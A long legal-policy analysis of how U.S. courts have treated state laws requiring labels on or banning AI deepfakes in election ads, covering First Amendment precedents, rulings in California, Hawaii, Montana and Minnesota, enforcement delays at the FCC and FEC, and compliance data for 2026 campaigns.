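Courts apply exacting scrutiny to campaign finance disclosure, so the state must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important interest. Since 2021, when the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists, the state must also show that the requirement is narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive option. States cannot rely on the even more lenient test from Red Lion.

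The outcome often depends on which test the court applies. Opponents of an AI label can nearly always suggest a less restrictive alternative, such as a public education campaign. Strict scrutiny requires the state to prove that the campaign would not work, while exacting scrutiny requires only a reasonable fit between the label and the problem.

### Why sponsor disclosure survived

In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Court struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld the requirement to report contributions and spending. It reasoned that disclosure tells voters where the money comes from, discourages corruption and helps officials enforce contribution limits. In McConnell v. FEC (2003), it upheld a requirement that broadcast ads naming a candidate shortly before an election identify their sponsors. The justices mentioned a group called Republicans for Clean Air, which was funded by two brothers.

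Citizens United v. FEC (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections, is also the best precedent for requiring labels on AI-generated campaign content. The group Citizens United wanted to promote a hostile film about Hillary Clinton with television ads, some only ten seconds long. It complained that a spoken notice required by federal law took up four seconds of each ad. Eight of the nine justices upheld the notice because it stopped nobody from speaking and helped viewers judge the ad. They also rejected the objection that the rule covered broadcast ads but not print or online ones. That should encourage lawmakers who can regulate only part of the market.

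A state can argue that an AI label works the same way as a sponsor line. The sponsor keeps its whole message, and a short label takes less than four seconds. The sponsor also knows how it made the ad, just as it knows who paid, and viewers may have no other way to find out. The comparison is weaker because a sponsor line identifies the speaker, while an AI label comments on the message and may contradict it.

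### Anonymous leaflets and government notices

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court ruled in her favor in McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995). Ohio argued the rule helped prevent fraud and libel, but the Court noted that the state already had laws against false campaign statements and that the rule covered leaflets that were not even arguably misleading. It also thought that a name on a personal leaflet reveals more than a report of campaign spending does.

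Someone who makes a deepfake at home and posts it is more like McIntyre than Citizens United. This supports limiting a labeling rule to people who spend money on ads.

NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) concerned notices that California required from pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. Centers without a medical license had to say so in their advertising. The Court noted that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. It held that California had not justified the requirement and that the notice would drown out the center's own message. Wording and type size therefore matter in court as well as in persuasion research, and a court can strike down a label that takes up too much of an ad even if every word is true.

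### Lies about medals and candidates

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, introduced himself at a public meeting in 2007 as a winner of the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. A federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made the lie a crime, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in United States v. Alvarez (2012).

No opinion had a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected any general rule that false statements fall outside the First Amendment. He thought the government could instead publish a database of real medal winners. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan used a less strict test but agreed that the law was too broad. Breyer noted that lawful bans on lying, such as those on perjury and fraud, usually require proof of specific harm. In 2013, Congress passed a narrower law that punishes people who lie about medals to obtain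 money or another tangible benefit.

Lower courts then struck down laws against false campaign claims. Minnesota had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly publish a false statement about a ballot question. Groups that had campaigned against school levies challenged the law, and in 281 Care Committee v. Arneson (2014), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, held it unconstitutional. The judges thought opponents could answer false claims, and they worried that campaigns would file complaints to tie up their rivals.

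In 2010 Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned billboards accusing Representative Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus complained to Ohio's elections commission under the state's false-statement law, and the billboard company refused to put up the ads. In 2014 the Supreme Court let the group challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution, and the Sixth Circuit struck it down two years later.

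Both state laws required proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A similar requirement in a deepfake law would protect people who share a video innocently, but these cases suggest it would not be enough to make the law constitutional.

The Driehaus ruling also made it easier to challenge deepfake laws. A plaintiff can sue before a law is enforced against it if it intends to say something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and it faces a credible threat of enforcement.

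### California's AB 2839

California's AB 2839, the companion to its platform law AB 2655, banned realistic fakes of candidates that were likely to harm their reputation or chances of winning, along with some fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it. The law allowed satire and candidates' fakes of themselves if they were labeled.

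Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", sued after making a fake ad in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocks her own candidacy. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and another commentator, Kelly Chang Rickert, joined him. Judge John Mendez, of the federal trial court for eastern California, provisionally blocked the law in October 2024 and ruled for all three plaintiffs in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

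Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which both sides accepted as the minimum standard for a content-based limit on political expression. The law was content-based because it regulated speech by its topic. He also found viewpoint discrimination, since the law prohibited fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one.

California compared AB 2839 to rules against fraud and defamation. Mendez answered that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and suffer a loss, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Defamation law lets the injured person sue, but AB 2839 let almost anyone sue, which he worried would invite malicious cases.

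Mendez agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest, and he accepted evidence that deepfakes can mislead voters. The law failed because California had not shown that gentler methods would not work. He listed several:

- existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement
- a ban on false speech that actually causes voter intimidation, coercion or interference
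- a ban on false statements about the time, place or manner of voting
- a right to sue for injured candidates only
- fact-checking, public education and replies

The judge was overly optimistic about fact-checking. He cited expert evidence that Community Notes on X and the chatbot Grok already work on a large scale, but X often fails to show accurate notes to all users. Still, California had the burden of proof, and it lost partly because it could not show that it had tried anything else first.

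Mendez also found the law too vague. He gave the example of a fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please her supporters and alienate everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her chances. California's lawyer would not tell him whether the Harris video was illegal, although the state had argued earlier that a voter could have mistaken it for real.

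### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's law, Act 191, was broad, though it did not give everyone a right to sue. It prohibited anyone from distributing realistic fakes in election ads in reckless disregard of the risk that they would harm a candidate or change how people vote. It applied from February of each election year until the general election, about nine months. Unlike California's law, it did not mention satire, though a label made any deepfake legal.

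The Babylon Bee sued again, with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to share AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". Hawaii argued that the plaintiffs were in no danger because nobody would mistake satire for fact. But people had mistaken the Bee's articles for news before, and the state never promised not to prosecute. Judge Shanlyn Park allowed the case to proceed and struck the law down on January 30, 2026, three days before its restrictions were due to resume.

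Like Mendez, Park applied strict scrutiny and accepted that the state had a compelling interest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a weak record on whether the act was narrowly tailored. Nothing in the record showed that legislators had considered a less restrictive approach. The state conceded that much of what the act restricted was already defamation, and offered no evidence that existing law was inadequate. Its own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech to save money or effort.

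The act also probably covered more than its supporters intended. It applied to media made with "digital technology", a term it did not define. Hawaii's lawyer conceded that it covered a private message that only one person saw. Park also found the central test vague, because speakers had to estimate the risk that a post would change votes, and officials could estimate that risk differently for candidates they liked.

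### The exemption for broadcasters

Hawaii exempted broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers unless they helped create the deepfake. Online services had a similar exemption unless they knew the content was deceptive and meant to deceive residents. Legislators had good reason to protect stations, which under WDAY are immune from liability for candidates' ads.

Park did not discuss that federal rule. She treated the exemptions as speaker discrimination because they gave different speakers different obligations. Mendez had raised the same objection to California's more lenient rules for broadcasters and websites.

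If a state does not exempt stations, federal law will override part of its statute, but if it does, a challenger can use the exemption as evidence against the law. The state's best reply comes from Turner, the 1994 cable case, where the Supreme Court said that a difference between speakers calls for strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference for what the favored speakers say. Hawaii had no evident preference for stations' opinions. But it exempted them even for PAC ads, which they are free to refuse, so its exemption was wider than federal law required. Minnesota's exemption covers only ads that a station must carry and would be easier to defend.

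Drafters can avoid most of this by imposing the duty only on whoever buys the ad. Hawaii's Act 191 applied to anyone who conveyed the media "by any means", so it needed a list of people to exempt. A law that covers only sponsors does not need to mention stations or platforms. Even without the exemption, though, Act 191's focus on candidates and ballot issues was enough to trigger strict scrutiny.

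### Label size and satire

Hawaii's label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest text in it. Michigan's 17-word label closely matches what Hawaii required. In a widescreen video with a title in letters a tenth of the picture's height, a label that long would take about four lines at the same size and cover more than half the picture. If the video reused existing footage, its maker also had to cite the original source.

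California's label had a similar size rule. Mendez found that the label would fill the entire screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos. He compared it with a health warning that San Francisco had required on ads for sugary drinks, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2019 because it would have taken up 20% of each ad. New York and Michigan also tie the size of the label to the size of other text in the video, so their laws could face the same objection.

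Satire makes the problem worse because a parody depends on looking like the original. Mendez wrote that a compulsory label "would kill the joke", and Park quoted him. California offered to drop the type-size rule to save the rest, but Mendez refused because the remaining label would have applied to jokes and to candidates' own videos while leaving more harmful fakes unlabeled.

Mendez also rejected California's argument that a label should face only exacting scrutiny, as a sponsor line does. He relied on NIFLA and on a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. That is hard to reconcile with Citizens United, where the Supreme Court upheld compulsory words in political ads under exacting scrutiny, unless that milder test covers only facts about who is speaking and who is paying. No appeals court has yet decided whether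 an AI label counts as such a fact.

### Montana's label for negative ads

Montana avoided several of these mistakes. Its legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) applies to those who pay for or sponsor election communications, not to everyone who shares them. It exempts satire, even without a label, and stations that are paid to air a deepfake. On television the label need only be 4% of the picture's height, the same as a federal sponsor line, but it must stay readable throughout. Only candidates and parties may sue, and they need clear and convincing evidence.

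The law still defines a deepfake partly by its purpose, since the media must depict a candidate or party "with the intent to injure" their reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". The prescribed label for a video is 22 words long, and a spoken version must last at least eight seconds, more than a quarter of a 30-second radio ad.

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his committee, Accountability in State Government, mailed flyers with altered photographs of three candidates. The photographs showed the candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The candidates filed complaints, and Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, opened an investigation. Bartel sued in May 2026. The day before the August hearing, Gallus conceded that the flyers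 were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel.

That concession did not end the lawsuit. Judge Susan Watters found that Bartel and the committee still had good reason to fear enforcement, given what had happened in the primary (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). On September 16 she ruled that the law probably violated the First Amendment. She held that it discriminated by content and viewpoint and that Montana had not tailored it narrowly enough, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* on AI Challenge Watch, a case tracker kept by the lawyer Pamela Chestek.

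The viewpoint finding is the most useful part of the ruling for other states. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the measure as a disclaimer law for negative ads. Montana could reply that the law's words about deceiving voters also cover flattering fakes, but legislators did not need to mention injury, since a fake endorsement misleads viewers as much as a fake insult. A label rule should depend on whether the depicted event happened, regardless of whom it hurts.

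### Kohls v. Ellison

Minnesota's ban covers even labeled deepfakes, so it looks more vulnerable than Montana's law. It remains in force because judges have not ruled on the First Amendment question. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an injunction in 2024. Judge Laura Provinzino denied it in January 2025, finding that Kohls, who labels his videos as parody, had no standing and that Franson had waited too long.

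The state's expert on deception, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, used generative AI to help draft his report and missed the fake citations it produced. Provinzino would not let him file a corrected version, according to *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota’s Anti-“Deepfakes” Law* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog.

The Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026. It agreed that Franson had standing, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). But she had waited 16 months after the law passed, which undercut the "sense of urgency" expected of someone seeking emergency relief, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The decision gives other states little reassurance, because a plaintiff who sues promptly will avoid Franson's problem, and 281 Care Committee, which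 struck down an earlier Minnesota law on campaign falsehoods, binds the trial judge.

### Whom the rulings protect

| Law | Latest ruling on the injunction | Whom it protects | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Permanent injunction, August 2025 | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert | None apparent; the state did appeal the ruling on AB 2655 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Permanent injunction, January 2026 | Everyone the state defendants could act against | None apparent |
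| Montana SB 25 | Preliminary injunction, September 2026 | Bartel and his committee | None listed by AI Challenge Watch |
| Minnesota deepfake ban | Denial of an injunction upheld, February 2026 | Nobody | Decided; the lawsuit continues in the trial court |

Watters limited her order because of Trump v. CASA, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court curbed injunctions that protect people who have not sued. Other Montana sponsors must still label their deepfakes or risk a penalty, though they could cite her reasoning in court.

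California, Hawaii and Montana all belong to the Ninth Circuit, and Mendez and Park relied heavily on that court's precedents. Trial court rulings do not bind other judges, even in the same district, and no federal appeals court has decided whether a state election deepfake law violates the First Amendment. The three losses show how trial judges in one circuit see the question, and a state in another circuit could still win.

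### What states may regulate

Mendez and Park left room for narrower laws. A state may punish fraud, so it can prosecute someone who uses a candidate's cloned voice to collect donations. The donor relies on the lie and loses money, which is the harm Breyer looked for in Alvarez.

Bans on impersonation are a closer question. As Kennedy said in Alvarez, laws against posing as a federal officer are valid because they protect the workings of government. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, supporting California, compared AB 2839 with those laws and with laws against misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly". The comparison fits a robocall made to seem as if it comes from a candidate well, but it does not fit the NRSC's Talarico video, which carried the committee's own name.

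Defamation law covers some of the worst deepfakes, such as a forged confession to a crime, and whoever generated the video can hardly deny knowing it was false. The law is harder to apply to minor fabrications.

A law against false information about voting is the most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Mendez suggested such a law as a narrower alternative, and Hawaii already had one.

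Defenders of broader laws argue that a deepfake differs from an ordinary lie. When a PAC claims that Talarico said something, viewers who distrust the PAC can discount the claim. A convincing video of him saying it looks like evidence, and viewers have to weigh his denial against what they think they saw. The expert for California and Hawaii called political deepfakes "sticky", and experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky support that description. Many people in them relied on a deepfake even after a warning.

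The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii answered that written misinformation is also convincing, hard to dislodge and quick to spread. That is a fair objection to claims that deepfakes are unique, but what the state needs to prove is that replies and education leave a serious problem unsolved. The research on warnings helps a state make that case for a ban, but it also helps opponents of a label argue that the label will not work.

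### Testing four model rules

The rulings make it possible to estimate how a new law would fare. Suppose a legislature is considering these four drafts.

| Draft | What it would require |
|---|---|
| General ban | Nobody may distribute a realistic fake of a candidate that is likely to hurt the candidate's chances |
| Voting-fraud ban | Nobody may knowingly use false information about when, where or how to vote, or pose as an election official or candidate, to keep people from voting |
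| Label on all AI ads | Every political ad that uses AI must say so in the ad |
| Label on paid impersonation | Anyone who spends more than $1,000 to run an ad containing a realistic fake of a real person must state in the ad that it is not a real recording |

The general ban would almost certainly fail in the Ninth Circuit because it regulates by topic and viewpoint, its test of likely harm is vague, and it covers satire that fools people. Adding a satire exemption and an intent requirement would help, but Montana's milder law had both. The ban's prospects in the Eighth Circuit are also poor because of *281 Care Committee*. Narrowing it to knowing falsehoods that injure a candidate would turn it into a defamation law, which every state already has.

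**The voting-fraud ban** has the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge because it concerns verifiable facts and requires intent to stop people from voting. It should apply to any medium, since a state that punished a cloned voice announcing the wrong polling date but ignored a forged letter would have trouble justifying the difference. Its provision on posing as a candidate matters because a call like the New Hampshire one can discourage voting without misstating a date. But the ban would not cover the Talarico video, the fake Cornyn dance or most other well-known deepfakes of 2026.

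**The label on all AI ads** avoids viewpoint discrimination and spares officials from deciding what is deceptive. Its weakness is the state's interest in requiring it. A state can explain why voters should know that a confession is fake, but it would struggle to explain why they need a notice about an AI-generated image of a factory floor. The rule would fail under strict scrutiny, and even under exacting scrutiny a judge could find that it burdens too many harmless ads. Moving the information from the ad to the sponsor's campaign finance report would bring the rule much closer to the disclosure requirements upheld in Buckley, because the sponsor's message would not change.

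The label on paid impersonation is closest to Citizens United. It applies to the buyer, so stations and platforms need no exemption, and the $1,000 threshold leaves out people like McIntyre. It avoids the defect in Montana's law because it covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. "This is not a real recording" takes about 2.4 seconds to say, or 8% of a 30-second ad. The on-screen label should have a fixed size, such as the 4% of picture height used for federal sponsor lines, so that it doesn't grow with the title.

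Drafters still face difficult choices about whether to exempt consensual depictions and satire. If the rule exempts depictions made with the subject's consent, candidates can translate their own speeches with AI and skip the label, but most unlabeled fakes will then be flattering and most labeled ones hostile. Park suspected Hawaii's law of a similar bias in practice. Requiring the label regardless of consent would be safer in court, although a campaign should be free to add that the words are its candidate's own. Exempting satire would spare comedians who buy ads, but officials would have to decide what counts as satire, and Montana's commissioner took months to decide whether Bartel's flyers qualified.

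A trial judge in the Ninth Circuit would probably still strike this rule down today, because strict scrutiny would apply and the state would have to prove that education and fact-checking cannot achieve the same result. The rule would have better odds in a circuit that accepts the comparison with sponsor lines. Even the Ninth Circuit, applying exacting rather than strict scrutiny, refused in 2023 to block a San Francisco rule that made political ads name a committee's major donors. A state would also have the evidence that Hawaii lacked if it had tested its label against education and fact-checking before passing the law.

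The drawback of a rule this narrow is that it covers only paid content. It would cover Paxton's deepfake of Talarico if his campaign paid to run it, subject to the limits federal law puts on state rules for federal candidates. It would not cover the NRSC's video, which spread mostly without paid promotion.

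## Enforcing the rule before election day

A labeling rule that survives in court still has to work in the few days when voters see the ad. The broadcast rules often work that fast, but rarely because a regulator acts.

### Why stations comply

Most stations follow the political rules without waiting for an order. In 2024, for example, NBC gave Donald Trump free airtime without an FCC ruling. The FCC knows who holds every license, and a station must apply for renewal every eight years and cannot close after the election and reopen under a new name. Rival campaigns do much of the monitoring because they can read the political file and benefit from any violation they find. A small FCC staff also takes calls from stations and campaigns and settles many disputes that way.

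FCC guidelines set modest starting fines of $9,000 for breaking the political advertising rules and $4,000 for leaving out a sponsor's name. Losing a license is a far worse penalty, but it almost never happens. In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the license of WXUR, a Pennsylvania radio station controlled by the preacher Carl McIntire, partly because the station had violated the fairness doctrine. It went off the air in 1973.

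License renewal usually works as a deadline for fixing problems. In July 2020 the FCC settled with six large radio companies, including iHeartMedia, Cumulus and Entercom, that had not posted their political records online on time. The companies agreed to appoint compliance officers and report to the agency. They paid no fines, because the pandemic had cut radio's advertising revenue. Many smaller stations signed similar agreements while their renewals were pending.

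The sponsor of a deepfake has no equivalent of a broadcast license to lose and is often not a candidate. Outside groups paid for 77% of the advertising in the Texas Senate race between September 28 and October 11, 2026, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Ken Paxton's campaign paid for less than 1%. A penalty that applies only to candidates, such as losing the lowest unit charge, would have had almost no effect on the Republican side of that race.

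### How long FCC cases take

When a station does resist, the FCC can take years.

| Dispute | Start | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter's request for prime time | Complaint, October 1979 | FCC ruling, November 1979 | 22 days |
| Daniel Becker's anti-abortion ads | 1992 | FCC order in 1994, overturned in court in 1996 | 2 years, then 2 more |
| Airtime in the Scott Walker recall | 2012 | Staff ruling, 2014 | About 2 years |
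| Cumulus ads that did not name the utility behind them | 2011 | $540,000 settlement, January 2016 | More than 4 years |

Carter's case shows that the commission can move quickly when everyone agrees on the facts. But the networks appealed, and the Supreme Court did not rule until July 1981, eight months after Carter lost the election. A dispute over a deepfake would probably start more slowly, because the commission would first have to find out how the ad was made.

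### The FEC's ties and missing members

The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Opening an investigation or imposing a penalty takes four votes, so a 3–3 tie ends a complaint. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who left in 2017, counted ties on about 3% of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and about 30% in 2016.

Reaching agreement can also take years. In October 2017, the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Hillary Clinton's campaign and the Democratic National Committee had hidden payments for research on Trump. In March 2022, the FEC announced fines of $8,000 for the campaign and $105,000 for the committee.

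The commission also needs four members for a quorum, which it lost on May 1, 2025. One Republican had resigned in January, Trump had removed the Democrat Ellen Weintraub in February, and another Republican left at the end of April. A third Republican resigned that October, leaving two Democrats. Without a quorum, staff can still receive complaints and campaign finance reports, but the commission cannot open investigations, approve fines or write rules. Two new members would restore the quorum, but all four would have to agree before the commission could act.

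Even a full commission could not act on an ad released in the last days of a campaign. By law, the FEC has five days to notify the person accused, who then has 15 days to answer. A complainant can sue the agency for failing to act, but only after 120 days.

### The Biden robocall

The robocall that cloned Joe Biden's voice is the best test so far of what happens to someone who uses a deepfake against voters. On January 21, 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of people heard the fake voice tell them to save their vote for November. Caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic chair. The next day, the state attorney general's office announced that the message appeared to be artificial and told voters to disregard it.

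Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the calls. He said he had paid a magician $150 to make the recording and wanted to warn the country about AI. He had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, though Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the calls.

The FCC responded within weeks by banning AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*), ruling that an existing law on artificial voices covers them. It proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer in May and made it final in September. The fine was based on the false caller ID, not the cloned voice, so the commission would have needed a different legal basis if Kramer had used his own number.

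New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyer argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved it, and that the recording never named Biden. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges.

Kramer told the Associated Press after the verdict that he would not pay the FCC's fine. When someone refuses to pay, the Justice Department must sue to collect, and the person can contest the facts again in court. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. Unlike Kramer, it needs the FCC's permission to operate, much as a station does, which gave it a reason to settle.

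### New York: the Blakeman ads

State laws have had a similar record. By July 2026, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, was defending a series of AI ads about Governor Kathy Hochul. He called them humorous, while a spokesman for Hochul's campaign called them "straight up lying" (ABC7 New York, *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads*, 2026).

On August 10 the state Democratic Party, through its chairman, Jay Jacobs, complained to the Board of Elections that Blakeman was breaking the law on AI labels (Hughes 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*; Kovac 2026, *State Democratic chair files complaint against Blakeman over AI campaign ads*). His AI ads include videos in which a synthetic Hochul seems to rob a bank and gambles with taxpayers' money at a poker table (Cruz 2026, *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for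 Dems angry about his AI ads*). Blakeman promised to continue. "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny," he said.

He kept his word. A later 43-second ad shows two people walking through a sunny park who introduce themselves as Hochul and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City. *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* (Cole, 2026) describes the ad as imitating a commercial for prescription medication. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that small text naming Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor stays on screen throughout, but that the ad never mentions AI. The campaign therefore followed the old rule on disclosing sponsors but ignored the new one on disclosing AI.

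The board apparently did not rule before the election. New York's AI provision lets a depicted candidate seek an injunction in court, but the Democrats' complaint went to the board, which has two commissioners from each major party. On October 14, Attorney General Letitia James took a different approach, reissuing a guide to spotting and reporting AI election misinformation (Katz, 2026, *AG James releases updated guide on AI election misinformation*).

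Jacobs also objected that Blakeman was using public matching funds to pay for unlawful activities. New York adds public money to small donations for candidates who join its program, and that money is the closest thing a campaign has to a broadcast license. A state could suspend payments to a participant who ignored an order to label an ad, which would hurt the campaign within days. Suspension would not work against outside groups, which receive no matching funds.

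### Oregon: the Lockwood videos

Oregon passed its AI label law in 2024, but nobody tested it until 2026, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026). Jonathan Lockwood, who was seeking the Republican nomination for a seat in Congress, posted a series of unlabeled AI videos on Facebook. In one, Representative Janelle Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek, both Democrats, menace terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. Bynum has claws and Kotek's eyes glow red. The video had more than 300,000 views by early July.

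On May 15, four days before the primary, Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in another district, asked the state to investigate. Lockwood lost the primary, and the inquiry was still open on July 9. If investigators find a violation, they have to go to court, where a judge can impose a fine of up to $10,000.

Lockwood has a good defense. The law covers only depictions that a reasonable person would believe, and it exempts satire and parody. His depiction included claws and glowing eyes. He also calls the law unconstitutional and the complaint an attempt to censor him. Because he was running for Congress, he could also argue that federal election law overrides the state law. A judge may therefore have to settle three legal questions before deciding on a fine.

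The state's other investigation concerns a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission who may have used AI images of herself in campaign materials. Neither investigation involves a convincing fake of an opponent, the kind of deepfake that worried the legislators who passed the law.

### Michigan's first tests

Michigan's law had been in force for two years by the summer of 2026, but AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint by July 13, according to Hermani (2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*). One reason is that some sponsors complied. Aric Nesbitt's tractor ad, for example, carried the full notice the law requires. Another candidate for governor, Perry Johnson, published a six-minute online ad in which he dodges punches from his rival John James.

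Nesbitt's notice is the best evidence from these three states that a label law changes what campaigns do. But he had a synthetic Dana Nessel read it, which turned the notice into another joke at an opponent's expense.

None of the three states had reported a fine, conviction or court order against a sponsor as of the latest news accounts, from September for New York and July for Oregon and Michigan. Montana's commissioner also imposed no penalty over Dan Bartel's flyers.

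Prosecutors in New York City used an older law in June 2026, when they charged a former City Council candidate with forgery. They alleged that he had used AI to make fake endorsements and news articles (ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026)). A forgery charge does not depend on whether the content was labeled or how close the election was, but it suits fake documents better than a fake speech.

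### The Wesleyan count

The Wesleyan Media Project's list of AI ads also shows how many of them carry labels.

| Report in 2026 | Ads | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

In September, unlabeled ads made up 69% of the list but 78% of the spending, so the labeled ads tended to be cheaper (Wesleyan Media Project). Deck reported a total of $187 million after the election but gave no figure for labels. The project found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 cycle, according to Greenwood, which would explain the claim of a 3,000-fold increase.

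About 16 of the first 33 ads on the list had labels. The share fell to 27% (about 35 of 131) among ads the project added between May and September, and to roughly 15% (about nine of 56) among those it added between September and October. Campaigns may have become less careful as AI ads grew common, but the coders may also have become better at finding unlabeled ads. Labeled ads are the easiest to find, so the true share of AI ads with labels is probably lower than the list suggests.

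It is tempting to read the 69% as a violation rate, but many of those sponsors broke no law:

- **Place.** The 220 ads on the October list ran in 34 states, and Greenwood counts only 30 states that require a disclaimer. At least four of the 34 states therefore had no such rule.
- **Date.** The most common window covers the last 90 days, which began on August 5 for the November election. An ad that stopped running in July could be legal without a label unless a primary was near.
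- **Office.** Texas and Louisiana exclude federal candidates, who sponsored or appeared in many of the best-known ads.
- **Sponsor.** Laws differ on who must add a label, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains, and many cover campaigns but not ordinary social media users, according to The Express Tribune (2026). California's label rule applies to political committees, so it did not cover the videos that supporters made for Spencer Pratt.
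- **Content.** The list includes any ad with AI-generated material, while most state laws cover only realistic depictions of things that did not happen.

The project's data can also overstate compliance, because it records whether an ad discloses AI but not whether the notice meets the state's rules on wording and size. A notice as faint as the NRSC's could count as a label.

In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026), the project's directors blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing labels. That is a fair explanation for some ads, but not for Blakeman's, because his state had a rule and his campaign knew about it. To calculate the violation rate, researchers would have to record each ad's state, dates, sponsor, office and content, then apply the law of every state where it ran. The project already has most of that information.

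### An ad released ten days before the vote

Suppose a PAC releases an unlabeled deepfake on Saturday, October 24, 2026, ten days before the general election. It shows Tom Lee, a candidate for governor, confessing to a bribe he never took. The table gives the earliest date each remedy could plausibly help him. The dates for the fines and the verdict assume the authorities work as fast as they did in Oregon and New Hampshire.

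| Remedy | Date | Before November 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Station drops the ad after a letter from Lee's lawyers | October 24–26 | Yes |
| Official correction, as in Maryland | October 25–26 | Yes, but only for false claims about voting |
| Court declaration, as in Arizona | October 28 | Yes |
| Injunction against the PAC | About October 30 | Perhaps |
| State fine, at Oregon's pace | Investigation still open on December 20 | No |
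| Federal fine, at the pace of the robocall case | June 30, 2027 | No |
| Criminal verdict, at the pace of the robocall case | March 16, 2028 | No |

Many people will have voted before any of these dates. Arizona starts mailing ballots 27 days before an election, so some voters could return theirs before the ad appeared.

**An injunction** is the only one of these remedies that orders the PAC to stop. Lee's lawyers could file on Monday, October 26, but the judge would want to hear from the PAC, and the PAC could appeal. American courts are also very reluctant to forbid speech before a full trial, even when it is probably libelous. An injunction would not bind strangers who had already copied the video. It is most useful against a sponsor that has booked airtime through election day.

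A fine can only deter the next sponsor, and most fines are too small to do that. Arizona fines the maker of an unlabeled deepfake $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day afterward, according to Wilson and Woynerowski's *Don't California My Arizona*. Lee's PAC would owe $100 on election day. If it had run the ad for the whole 90-day window, it would owe $2,025, about the price of two issue-group spots in Portland, Maine. Oregon's maximum fine is higher, at $10,000, but a sponsor who sees a one-in-ten chance of paying it faces an expected cost of $1,000.

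### Corrections and declarations

An official correction like Maryland's can work in a day because the state's elections administrator can state the polling dates without anyone's permission. New Hampshire issued its warning about the Biden calls the day after they went out, before polls opened. A correction also raises few First Amendment problems because it does not silence anyone.

Maryland's duty would not help Lee because it does not cover claims about candidates. If it did, an election official would have to tell voters a week before the vote that one candidate was right and the other side's ad was false. Few officials could do that and keep both parties' trust.

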